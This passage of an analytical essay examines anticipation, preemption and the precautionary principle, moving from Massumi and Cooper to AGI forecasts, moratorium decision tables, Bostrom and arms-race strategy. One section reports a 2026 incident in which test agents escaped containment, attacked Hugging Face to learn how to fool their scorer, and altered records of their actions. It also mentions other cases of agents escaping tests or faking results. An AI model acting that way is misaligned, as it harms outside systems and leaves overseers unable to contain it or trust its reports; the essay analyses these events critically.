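Fear plays a larger part in Brian Massumi's account. His 2005 conference paper, *The Future Birth of the Affective Fact*, describes an alert over a white powder at Montreal's airport in May of that year. The authorities closed the airport, sent in men in decontamination suits and used police to control the crowd. Airports elsewhere delayed flights, and television covered the alert live. A day later, the authorities identified the powder as flour.

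Massumi's argument begins with a threat that has no definite form. Earlier governments practised prevention or deterrence, which both assume that officials can examine a threat and find its causes, as Philipp Kender explains in *Ontopower by Brian Massumi*, a Society and Space review of Massumi's later book. Preemption starts where officials cannot do this. In *National Enterprise Emergency*, Massumi even calls today's threats indistinguishable from the general environment, so officials have nothing in particular to examine.

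Massumi next argues that fear of a disruption is already a disruption. He takes the idea partly from economics, where investors who fear a recession and stop spending help to bring one on. He points out that one of the first official responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 was a plea to the public to keep shopping.

Officials then respond to the fear, and their response has real effects. At Montreal, passengers missed flights because of a feared poisoning that had not occurred. Massumi therefore holds that preemption "does not prevent, it effects", meaning that it brings the consequences of an event into the present without the event occurring.

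Those consequences then come to look like evidence. Reporters went on calling the incident a "toxic substance alert", and Massumi never saw anyone call it a flour alert. He thinks that with enough repetition, people conclude there was something toxic at the airport. He calls this an "affective fact", a feeling that has the certainty people expect from a fact.

After that, officials cannot be wrong. If the powder had been anthrax, they would have had it under control, and since it was flour, they had shown that they could have controlled anthrax. In *Ontopower*, Massumi (2015) extends the argument to war, contending that threats are now "felt into reality" whether or not credible intelligence supports them. He reduces the case for invading Iraq to two hypothetical claims, that Saddam Hussein might have possessed weapons of mass destruction and that he was bound to use any he possessed. In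 July 2004, after searchers had found no stockpiles, President Bush defended the war in much this way, arguing that Saddam had the capability to make such weapons and could have passed that capability to terrorists.

### What a search can disprove

Massumi is right that officials can make threats impossible to disprove, but they do this through their choice of wording. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a country has a hidden stockpile, and that inspectors would find it nine times out of ten if it existed. Before the search, there is a 6 per cent chance that the stockpile exists and the inspectors will miss it, and a 40 per cent chance that it does not exist. If they find nothing, the adviser should lower the estimate that it exists to 6 in 46, or about 13 per cent.

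Now suppose the adviser claims only that the country could have built a stockpile some day. Inspectors would be about as likely to find an empty warehouse whether this is true or false, so their report is little evidence either way. Whether the country has the factories, scientists and money to build one would be better evidence. An official who switches from "has" to "could have" after the search is making a weaker claim that needs different evidence, and listeners can ask for it.

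"It could have happened" is also sometimes a good defence. A householder whose home never burns down was still sensible to insure it, because the record of past fires justified the premium. Airports can use past cases in the same way. After the anthrax letters of 2001, police dealt with thousands of suspicious powders, nearly all harmless. An airport can compare the number of real cases with the cost of a day's closure and decide whether to close only one hall next time. Critics can therefore challenge a policy on alerts even if they may have no grounds to fault a single alert.

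The claim that the fear *is* the disruption also confuses causing the feared event with causing a different disruption. Depositors who panic and withdraw their money can cause the bank failure they feared, but the passengers at Montreal feared poisoning and were only delayed. Massumi's mechanism is strong for markets, where confidence is a large part of what is at stake, and much weaker for anthrax.

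Massumi's evidence is thin for so large a theory. He writes of the passengers after the flour alert that "no one is annoyed", but gives no interviews or survey. He also dates the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing to 1993. He cites the journalist Bob Woodward for the claim that Bush never sat down with his war cabinet to discuss the merits of the invasion, and that Colin Powell, the secretary of state, heard of the decision in a twelve-minute conversation. Massumi reads this as preemption doing away with deliberation. A simpler reading is that Bush had already decided and the threat was the reason he gave. In his Society and Space review, Kender similarly asks whether Massumi takes the administration's talk of preemption at face value and so inflates "a mere convenient justification for state aggression" into a new form of power.

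### Cooper on making the threat first

The social theorist Melinda Cooper gives preemption a more material form in *Pre-empting Emergence* (2006), which traces how American defence planners came to treat new infectious diseases and biological attack as a single problem. Microbes evolve constantly, so planners can't know in advance which will be dangerous next. If they refuse to wait for the next one, they can only take part in its emergence, by having a laboratory produce the dangerous variant first and then designing a defence against it. Cooper connects this approach with the Bush doctrine of striking before threats have formed, and with the biotechnology industry that stood to gain.

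Both connections have some support. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon planned to make a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, in order to test the American vaccine against it. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years under the Project BioShield law to buy drugs and vaccines for which the government was almost the only customer. But the anthrax plan was less speculative than Cooper's theory would suggest, since the Russians had already published their work.

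Her argument has an advantage over Massumi's because people can check it. Accident reports and audits bear on whether biodefence laboratories add to the danger. The worst case is the anthrax letters. The FBI concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them. He had died before any trial, and a National Academies committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history came from inside the country's biodefence programme.

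### Sound warnings and false ones

In both the vaccine and the flour cases, someone invoked a harm that had not happened, people felt afraid, authorities acted on healthy people, and the action had effects whether or not the harm was coming. Adams, Murphy and Clarke's five dimensions fit both cases, and so does Massumi's affective fact, with a little stretching. Yet the warning behind the vaccine was sound and the one about the flour was false. If every appeal to the future is a technique of power, then calling a particular appeal a technique of power does not help us decide whether to heed it.

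A defender can answer that these scholars never set out to judge the merits of warnings, just as sociologists of medicine can study how a hospital runs without knowing whether its drugs work. That is fair, as long as readers do not mistake the description for a refutation. Words like "regime" make that mistake easy because they suggest disapproval.

Adams, Murphy and Clarke accept that people can't refuse anticipation. A family that turns down the vaccine is still betting that the girl will stay well without it, and a government that ignores a warning is making its own forecast. They therefore argue that people who invoke a future should be accountable for how doing so affects others in the present, including the concerns it pushes aside.

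This seems right, but accountability for a forecast also has to include checking whether the forecast was accurate, which they leave out. We can hold Merck to account for its prices and its lobbying without knowing whether the vaccine works. But to decide whether Texas was wrong to require the vaccine, we also need to know how many cancers the order would have prevented, and we can learn that only from trials and cancer registries.

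### Carrying the analysis to AI

Mackenzie (2013) made early use of the 2009 paper's idea in *Programming subjects in the regime of anticipation*, a study of machine learning in social media. Mackenzie argued that software developers who build predictive systems, mostly to predict users' behaviour, come to live by anticipation themselves. Two papers from 2025 deal with forecasts of AGI.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, examines statements by leading figures in AGI, including blog posts, interviews, manifestos and company papers. He sorts the uncertainties in them into nine "arenas". Four concern the technology: what AGI is, what it would be for, when it will come and what it is worth. The other five concern its effects on governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics.

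Belsunces Gonçalves uses "deep hype" for promises so large and distant that nobody can verify them now. The excitement lasts much longer than ordinary hype, which ends when a product disappoints. Vague promises help because a narrowly defined product such as insulin either works or doesn't, and its backers struggle to recover if it fails. A machine that might do anything can attract both an investor who wants new drugs and another who wants cheap labour, and the hype can survive even if both are disappointed. He adds that people accept "sociotechnical fictions", imagined things presented with the authority of science, without noticing that someone imagined them.

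Belsunces Gonçalves is strongest on dates and money. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, forecast a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that a date like Altman's is near enough to create urgency and far enough off to avoid accountability. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest funding round ever for a private technology company. He also cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI, for their contract, as a system that earns $100 billion in profit. That definition can be checked, but it measures profit rather than intelligence.

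He does not explain how he chose the statements, so a reader can't tell whether he left out leaders who gave modest or precise forecasts. He discloses that ChatGPT helped him find some of the sources. He wrongly places an open letter from March 2023, which called for a pause in training the largest models, six days after a Senate hearing held that May. The error matters a little because he uses the sequence to show how the alarm spread.

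More seriously, he assumes much of what he concludes. He cites researchers who think current methods can't produce AGI and others who think they already have, and then describes AGI as "not technically feasible" and therefore a fiction. He accepts that real progress in AI lends AGI credibility, but he doesn't ask whether that progress might be evidence that AGI is feasible. METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models complete, for instance, could have stayed flat, but they rose.

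It is also unclear what would count against deep hype. According to the theory, leaders who promise AGI soon create urgency, those who promise it later escape scrutiny, those who offer hope attract money, and those who voice fear look like responsible guardians. Belsunces Gonçalves even counts Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants governments to shut down advanced AI development, among the "cyberlibertarians", whom he defines partly by their rejection of democratic regulation. A theory that fits every statement has the same fault that Massumi finds in preemption. Some of it could be tested, though. Belsunces Gonçalves suggests that timelines shift with funding cycles. To check this, someone could match every dated forecast by a company head against the company's fundraising, and compare the pattern with forecasts by people who have nothing to sell.

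*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a smaller and tidier set of material, three manifesto-like texts that each represent a camp in the argument over AI risk. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) calls for faster development. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (2022) puts marginalised communities first and defends the right not to build a technology.

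They read each text for its view of the future and the social order, the role it gives science, and how much room it leaves for human choice. On choice, they unexpectedly found that all three camps treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the camp's own remedy, whether an international "off switch", free markets or community organising. Each camp therefore makes its own demand. Andreessen's is the most striking because he reverses the usual duty of caution, calling deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

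Oldenburg and Papyshev call this shared pattern determinism, but much of it is conditional forecasting. A doctor who tells a patient that he will lose his foot unless he treats his diabetes isn't a fatalist. MIRI wants governments to act because it thinks action could still work. When Oldenburg and Papyshev turn to policy, they find one kind of determinism or another in the European Union, the United States, Brazil, Russia and China, so the label is not very informative about any of them. They include the EU because it sorts AI systems into risk classes in advance, which is also roughly how regulators treat medical devices.

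Three texts are enough for a close reading and can show that an idea exists, but not that it influences officials. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the press or some other route, and they suggest interviews to find out. Their abstract goes further, promising to examine how these visions "shape governance decisions". They show only that some manifestos resemble some policies, which could be because both respond to the same technology.

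Their own proposal is that governments learn from the visible harm AI systems do, compensate people for it, and adjust the rules as evidence comes in. They anticipate the objection that some harms may leave no time to learn, and reply that distant catastrophes should serve as hypotheses to test and debate. They point to America's nuclear regulator, which models rare accidents and also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and Fukushima. But they concede that reactors have failed and left people alive to study the failure, whereas those who warn about superintelligence expect no second chance. They leave open whether the comparison holds. MIRI's whole case depends on that question, and examining who tells the story cannot settle it.

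## The case for precaution

Oldenburg and Papyshev left open what governments should do about a harm they have no time to learn about. Advocates of precaution answer that a government should limit the process leading to such a harm while it still can, even if nobody has proved the danger.

Advocates of precaution often cite asbestos. Doctors were connecting it with lung disease early in the twentieth century, but the cancers take decades to appear and governments waited for firmer proof. Britain banned the last type only in 1999, and around 2,000 people a year there still die of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists neglected early warnings like these among the main motives for precaution. Wrongly allowing a lethal material is also harder to undo than wrongly banning a safe one, because a government can lift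 a ban but can't remove asbestos fibres from people's lungs.

### From *Vorsorge* to Rio

*Vorsorge* means foresight, or taking care in advance. In the mid-1970s West Germany based its environmental policy on the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which let officials limit pollution before scientists had settled what harm it did. In 1983 the government made large power stations cut their sulphur emissions because forests seemed to be dying, although scientists disagreed about the cause. The forests mostly survived, which supporters can credit partly to the rule and critics can cite as a sign that the alarm was exaggerated.

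The philosopher Hans Jonas made a moral argument for precaution in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that modern technology affects people much further away in space and time than its makers can foresee, and that although people may gamble with their own lives, nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity. He proposed a "heuristic of fear", which gives pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones.

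Critics reply that anyone who keeps discounting the evidence on one side will end up with false beliefs. Defenders of Jonas's approach distinguish the scientist, who seeks the truth, from the regulator, who tries to avoid harm. I think this distinction supports only part of his idea. A regulator can estimate a danger without bias and still act when the estimate is low, so caution belongs in the decision rather than the forecast.

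The idea of precaution entered international documents with the United Nations' World Charter for Nature in 1982. Ten years later governments adopted the most quoted version, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, under which governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not put off cost-effective measures merely because the science is unsettled. This rule is quite mild, since it removes one excuse for doing nothing but doesn't tell governments what to do. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. A company would have to show that its factory is safe before building it, whereas under Rio it can build unless the government finds a good reason to limit it.

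### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the Rio version, which he considers close to a truism, since people wear seatbelts without expecting a crash. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) attacks the strong version, which requires governments to regulate any possible risk to health or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that nobody can follow this rule, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so the rule would forbid them all.

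Nuclear power is his clearest example. A country that gives up its reactors for fear of a meltdown may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. The strong rule counts against the reactors and the coal plants alike, and presumably also against going without electricity. (Germany, where the principle began, closed its last reactors in 2023 while it was still burning coal.)

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle only seems to give guidance because people look at one risk at a time. They notice the dangers that come easily to mind, care more about losses than missed gains, trust nature more than technology, and overlook how likely the harm is and what else the remedy will do. This helps explain why Europeans could be stricter than Americans about hormones in beef while Americans were stricter about mad cow disease in donated blood.

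The objection defeats the strong rule as he states it, but it doesn't follow that all risks deserve equal attention. Since then, the better defenders of precaution have tried to say which risks should come first.

### When the worst case should decide

Sunstein himself supports special precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is, and that politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits come long after they have left office. Officials may also face uncertainty in Knight's sense, where they can't assign probabilities to the outcomes. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he adds that when a harm can't be undone and regulators know little about it, they should pay for an "option" to prevent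 it later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share at a fixed price.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more exact rule. He started from maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose option A leads to either receiving $100 or being shot, option B leads to either receiving $50 or getting a slap on the wrist, and you have no idea of the odds. Under maximin, you would choose B.

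Maximin is a poor rule for most decisions. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, it favours the first, and gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody can reliably estimate how likely the outcomes are.
- The people choosing care little about what they could gain beyond the result that the safe option guarantees.
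- The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, doubts that many real cases meet the condition about gains. If avoiding a catastrophe costs a dollar, you should obviously pay, and you hardly need a principle to justify it. Serious disputes arise because precaution requires large sacrifices. He says a society that removed every worst case associated with AI would also lose extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

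He does defend maximin against the economists' charge that it assumes an infinite dislike of risk. That charge applies only when we know the odds, and maximin is meant for cases in which we don't. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the others, and what people would lose by avoiding it. We can often answer both roughly without probabilities.

A defender of Gardiner can also argue that some outcomes, with human extinction an obvious candidate, are so bad that no gain makes up for them. The case for precaution then depends almost entirely on whether the threat is realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars on all sides accept this condition and that far-fetched threats do not warrant precaution. The condition is still hard to apply. In 2006 Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for his rule, but Sunstein now finds that example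 badly out of date.

Some philosophers doubt that precaution can be reduced to a single rule. *There is no core to precaution* uses the varied practices of navigation to argue that no formula captures what careful people do. Stewart (2025), in *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability*, discusses Martin Peterson's argument that the precautionary principle becomes incoherent as a decision rule once stated precisely.

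### A moratorium in numbers

Suppose a government must either let companies continue developing superintelligence or impose a ten-year moratorium. The moratorium has a value of zero. If companies continue and people can control the superintelligence, the country gains 100. If people can't control it, the country loses 1,000. I invented these values, and only their relative sizes matter.

The worst result of going ahead is a loss of 1,000 and the worst result of the moratorium is zero, so under maximin the government chooses the moratorium. It would do so whether the chance of losing control was one in two or one in a million. If it had a probability *p* of losing control, it could calculate that going ahead is worth 100 − 1,100*p* on average, which is positive when *p* is below about 9 per cent.

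The example changes if the catastrophe is a hostile state building the machine first. In this version, people can control the machine, but if the country adopts a moratorium, a rival ignores it, builds the machine and dominates the country, which loses 500. If the country goes ahead, it wins the race and gains 100. The worst result of the moratorium is now much worse than the worst result of going ahead, so the same rule gives the opposite answer. The answer therefore depends on which catastrophe the person describing the problem chooses to include.

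An honest table has to include both:

| | Controllable, rival stops | Controllable, rival carries on | Uncontrollable, rival stops | Uncontrollable, rival carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | +100 | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Moratorium | 0 | −500 | 0 | −1,000 |

A rival's uncontrollable machine would also ruin the country that stopped. Both options therefore now have the same worst result, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

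Some writers on precaution prefer minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given outcome is how much better the other choice would have done. The largest regret is 1,000 for going ahead and 600 for the moratorium, so the moratorium wins. But if the loss from domination by the rival were more than 900 instead of 500, going ahead would win.

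Once probabilities are included, the choice depends on *p* and on the chance *q* that the rival carries on. The moratorium is then worth −500*q*(1 + *p*). If *p* is 20 per cent, the moratorium is better than going ahead as long as *q* is below 20 per cent. If *p* is 10 per cent, *q* has to be below 2 per cent. The table slightly overstates the value of going ahead, since it assumes that the country always wins the race.

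A moratorium that the rival also observes removes two columns of the table and brings back the first calculation. The argument for stopping is therefore much stronger for a joint halt that each side can check than for a halt by one country. (Some people would enforce a halt by force, which is closer to preemption.)

The table also assumes that nobody learns anything during the ten years. Suppose the rival stops, *p* is 10 per cent, and the country loses 10 by waiting, but researchers find out for certain whether people can control the machine. The country then builds it only if it is safe, which is worth 80 on average, while going ahead at once is worth −10. This is the option Sunstein has in mind. If the country learns nothing from the research, it still loses 10, so supporters of a moratorium ought to say what people would do during it.

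### Bostrom's urn

A moratorium may not hold forever, because someone else can make the same discovery. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he asks us to imagine that anyone could have made an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

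Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing banned acts, there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly. He defines devastation as at least the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a halving of world output for more than a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

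If it is true, he argues, general protection would need global governance and extremely effective preventive policing. He describes a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck. Software would classify what the wearer is doing and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could send a drone or the police. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, so states could watch everyone in the world for less than 1 per cent of world economic output.

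Without such a system, he says, states might use "unreliable indicators" to decide whom to lock up as possible attackers. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept a hundred innocent prisoners for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require a very accurate test. If one person in a million is a potential destroyer, there are about 8,000 in a world of 8 billion. A test that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would pick out 80 million innocent people, or 10,000 for each plotter. To get down to a hundred, it could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000.

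Bostrom acknowledges that despots could use the tags to prevent rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He offers no overall judgement, and says only that the hypothesis gives a reason for surveillance roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Sunstein's objection applies fully here, because permanent tyranny is also an irreversible catastrophe. Fitting everyone with a camera before anyone has threatened anything is also closer to preemption than to precaution by Anderson's test of what the state does, whereas a ban on a dangerous process leaves most people alone.

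### What happened at Hugging Face

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a call for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably. Signatories ranged from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Like the Wingspread group, they put the burden of proof on developers.

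In 2025 a critic could say that superintelligence did not meet Anderson's condition for precaution, that someone has already identified a determinate threat.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a set of security problems called ExploitGym. The agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, which peaked between 11 and 13 July (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

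When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI had not noticed that its own agents were responsible. It got in touch the next day as a worried customer, and found evidence of its agents' responsibility only on 20 July. Staff had already missed a chance to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents using the message board to move through the network, and that the people on call decided the test could continue.

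The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, in OpenAI's own systems. The harm to customers was small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test.

Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on its report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Agents also altered the records of what they had done. Such behaviour doesn't require malice. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for using forbidden routes, and a system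 trained that way may hide its tracks because doing so raises its score. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded this was as much a failure of alignment, in which agents pursue goals their makers did not intend, as of security.

Whether the incident meets Anderson's condition depends on which threat we mean. It clearly identified one threat, agents breaking out of tests and attacking outsiders. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR has documented 44 cases in which agents defied users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that laboratories can no longer guarantee containment.

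The incident did not involve a superintelligence permanently escaping human control. Schneier compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread beyond its author's control and disabled thousands of computers. American authorities prosecuted the author and set up an emergency response team, while computer development continued.

Even so, the attack is some evidence about the larger threat. Suppose that people who expect AI to escape control would have given an incident like this an 80 per cent chance of happening by 2026, and sceptics 40 per cent. Someone who previously put the larger threat at 5 per cent should now put it at about 9.5 per cent. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot", which seems right if it means a reason to look harder rather than proof.

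### Pauses and bans

The laboratories' pauses that followed are precaution in a strict sense, because each company stopped a process it could identify. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and delayed its Astra model, which it began to release on 3 September. Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models in late September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions.

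The companies lost something by pausing, but they decided when to stop and when to restart. The alert of 27 June is a good reason not to rely on their judgement alone.

Others wanted the whole industry to slow down. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally. The evaluators were the only measure Anthropic committed to adopting on its own, and they would let outsiders see more but would not by themselves slow development. Amodei's position is understandable given the figures above, since a company that slows down alone faces the same problem as a country that does.

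Also in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. Common Dreams reports more calls in November, after Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that the industry should stop assuming it is inevitable. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said that superintelligence isn't coming and that the danger lies in the people who control the technology.

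Opponents of a pause mostly answer that China would carry on. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, replies that China is worried too and that it is premature to give up on an agreement. Hinton estimates a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity. With the values I invented above, a joint halt is worthwhile across that range. But a country that stops unilaterally needs to be at least 80 per cent sure that its rival will also stop if the risk is 20 per cent, and 98 per cent sure if the risk is 10 per cent.

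## The case for acting first

A government has good reason to halt if it expects its rival to halt too. People who want to act first expect the rival to carry on, and they think whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to impose its will on everyone else, so they see pausing as the reckless choice.

In 2014 Bostrom called the prize a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead big enough for complete world domination. People who favour racing seldom use the term, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out, but they rely on the idea. Amodei, who now wants the industry to slow down, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should seek "robust military superiority" through AI and share the economic benefits with countries that supported the coalition.

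### Straight lines to 2027

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on how to control systems smarter than people, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. Its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing that goes into a model with the efficiency of the algorithms.

GPT-4, released in 2023, took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw computing to train as GPT-2 did in 2019. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms contributed another factor of 10 to 100. He says the models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He estimates that computing and algorithms each improve roughly threefold a year, or about tenfold together.

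Four more years at that rate would give a factor of 10,000. Aschenbrenner's headline figure is 100,000, which he can reach by multiplying his higher estimate for computing (a thousandfold by the end of 2027) by his best guess for algorithms (a hundredfold). He also expects gains from what he calls "unhobbling", such as giving models tools and letting them work through a problem in steps. He concludes that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. They would then speed up AI research, and superintelligence would follow soon after.

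The growth in computing is the best supported part of this argument. The comparison with school ages is much weaker, because nobody has a scale showing that the step from preschooler to school-leaver is as large as the step from school-leaver to research scientist. Aschenbrenner admits that the comparison is "highly imperfect". Kannegieter objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. But some of Aschenbrenner's shorter-range predictions did well. He expected models to soon match doctoral-level scientists on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and three months later OpenAI reported that its o1 model had beaten the experts the company recruited.

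The rest of his argument is about governments. In *The Project*, a later chapter, Aschenbrenner recalls that few American officials took Covid seriously in February 2020, yet within weeks Congress had voted to spend more than a tenth of national income. Similarly, Einstein wrote to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, but Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his early research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects a frightening demonstration of AI to push Washington to act in the same way around 2026 or 2027. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading laboratories will "voluntarily" merge into a government-led project, and Congress will spend trillions on chips and power.

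He argues that this would be better than leaving the work to companies, because a chief executive with sole command of a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, companies can't keep their secrets from Chinese spies, and competition tempts them to skimp on safety.

His best argument is that acting first lets democracies be cautious later. He wants them to have what *The Free World Must Prevail* calls a "healthy lead", so that they have room for mistakes. If America is a year ahead and a test suggests that its next model might deceive its makers, it can stop for three months and still be nine months ahead. If it were only two months ahead, the same stop would put it behind.

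Acting first works only if the leader uses the time gained. OpenAI's staff let the agents' test continue after the June 2026 alert, although no foreign army was about to overtake them.

### From "inevitable" to "sooner"

Aschenbrenner predicts a government project, and says that this main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". But he also writes that "if the government project is inevitable, earlier seems better", which turns the prediction into a recommendation. A reader who accepts that the project is inevitable can only argue about when it should start.

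*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* challenges the comparison between AGI and the atomic bomb. If AGI becomes an ingredient in thousands of products, the government can protect its military uses without controlling the whole industry that produces it. Governments handle most military technologies this way. For example, an air force keeps its radar designs secret without running every electronics factory.

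The leading American laboratories were still private companies at the end of 2026, but this is only weak evidence against Aschenbrenner because his date had not yet passed. Some of the spending he thought would need the government has arrived without it. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* compares the private data-centre scheme Stargate with the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which each cost about 0.4 per cent of national income at their peak. That share would now be about $100 billion a year, roughly what Stargate's backers have committed.

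Aschenbrenner also gains if people believe him, because in 2024 he started an investment fund that bets on the growth of AI. He may well have been investing based on a view he already held, which would be reasonable, but his readers ought to know about the fund.

### Threatening the other side's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) accepts much of what Aschenbrenner says about the gains from superintelligence but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google. Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

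Suppose the United States starts an all-out project to build superintelligence. The Americans may control it, which would leave China at their mercy, or lose control of it, which could kill everyone. Both outcomes are intolerable to China, so its leaders have a reason to stop the project before they know which will happen. They could do so because large data centres are hard to hide and depend on outside power and cooling. American leaders know this and hold back, and Chinese leaders hold back for the same reason.

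Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the great powers' situation. Their ladder of responses starts with spying, then rises to covert sabotage, such as an insider corrupting a training run, then to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply, and finally to missile strikes. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to make the ladder clear in advance, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections.

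They use the same argument against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which a congressional advisory commission had recommended in November 2024. They argue that its supporters assume rivals would not respond while America sought permanent dominance. Aschenbrenner does expect all-out attacks on his project, but he thinks the government could fend them off. The forecast alone doesn't determine the policy, because both sides start from almost the same forecast and Aschenbrenner wants to build the project while they want rivals to deter it.

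Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the proposal as a forecast that frightened great powers will attack each other's data centres and energy supplies. The historical evidence for this forecast is mixed. Saboteurs wrecked Norway's heavy-water plant in 1943, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to America and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. But the first attack took place during a war, and neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's bomb programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A government may be even more reluctant to strike a country that can strike back with nuclear weapons.

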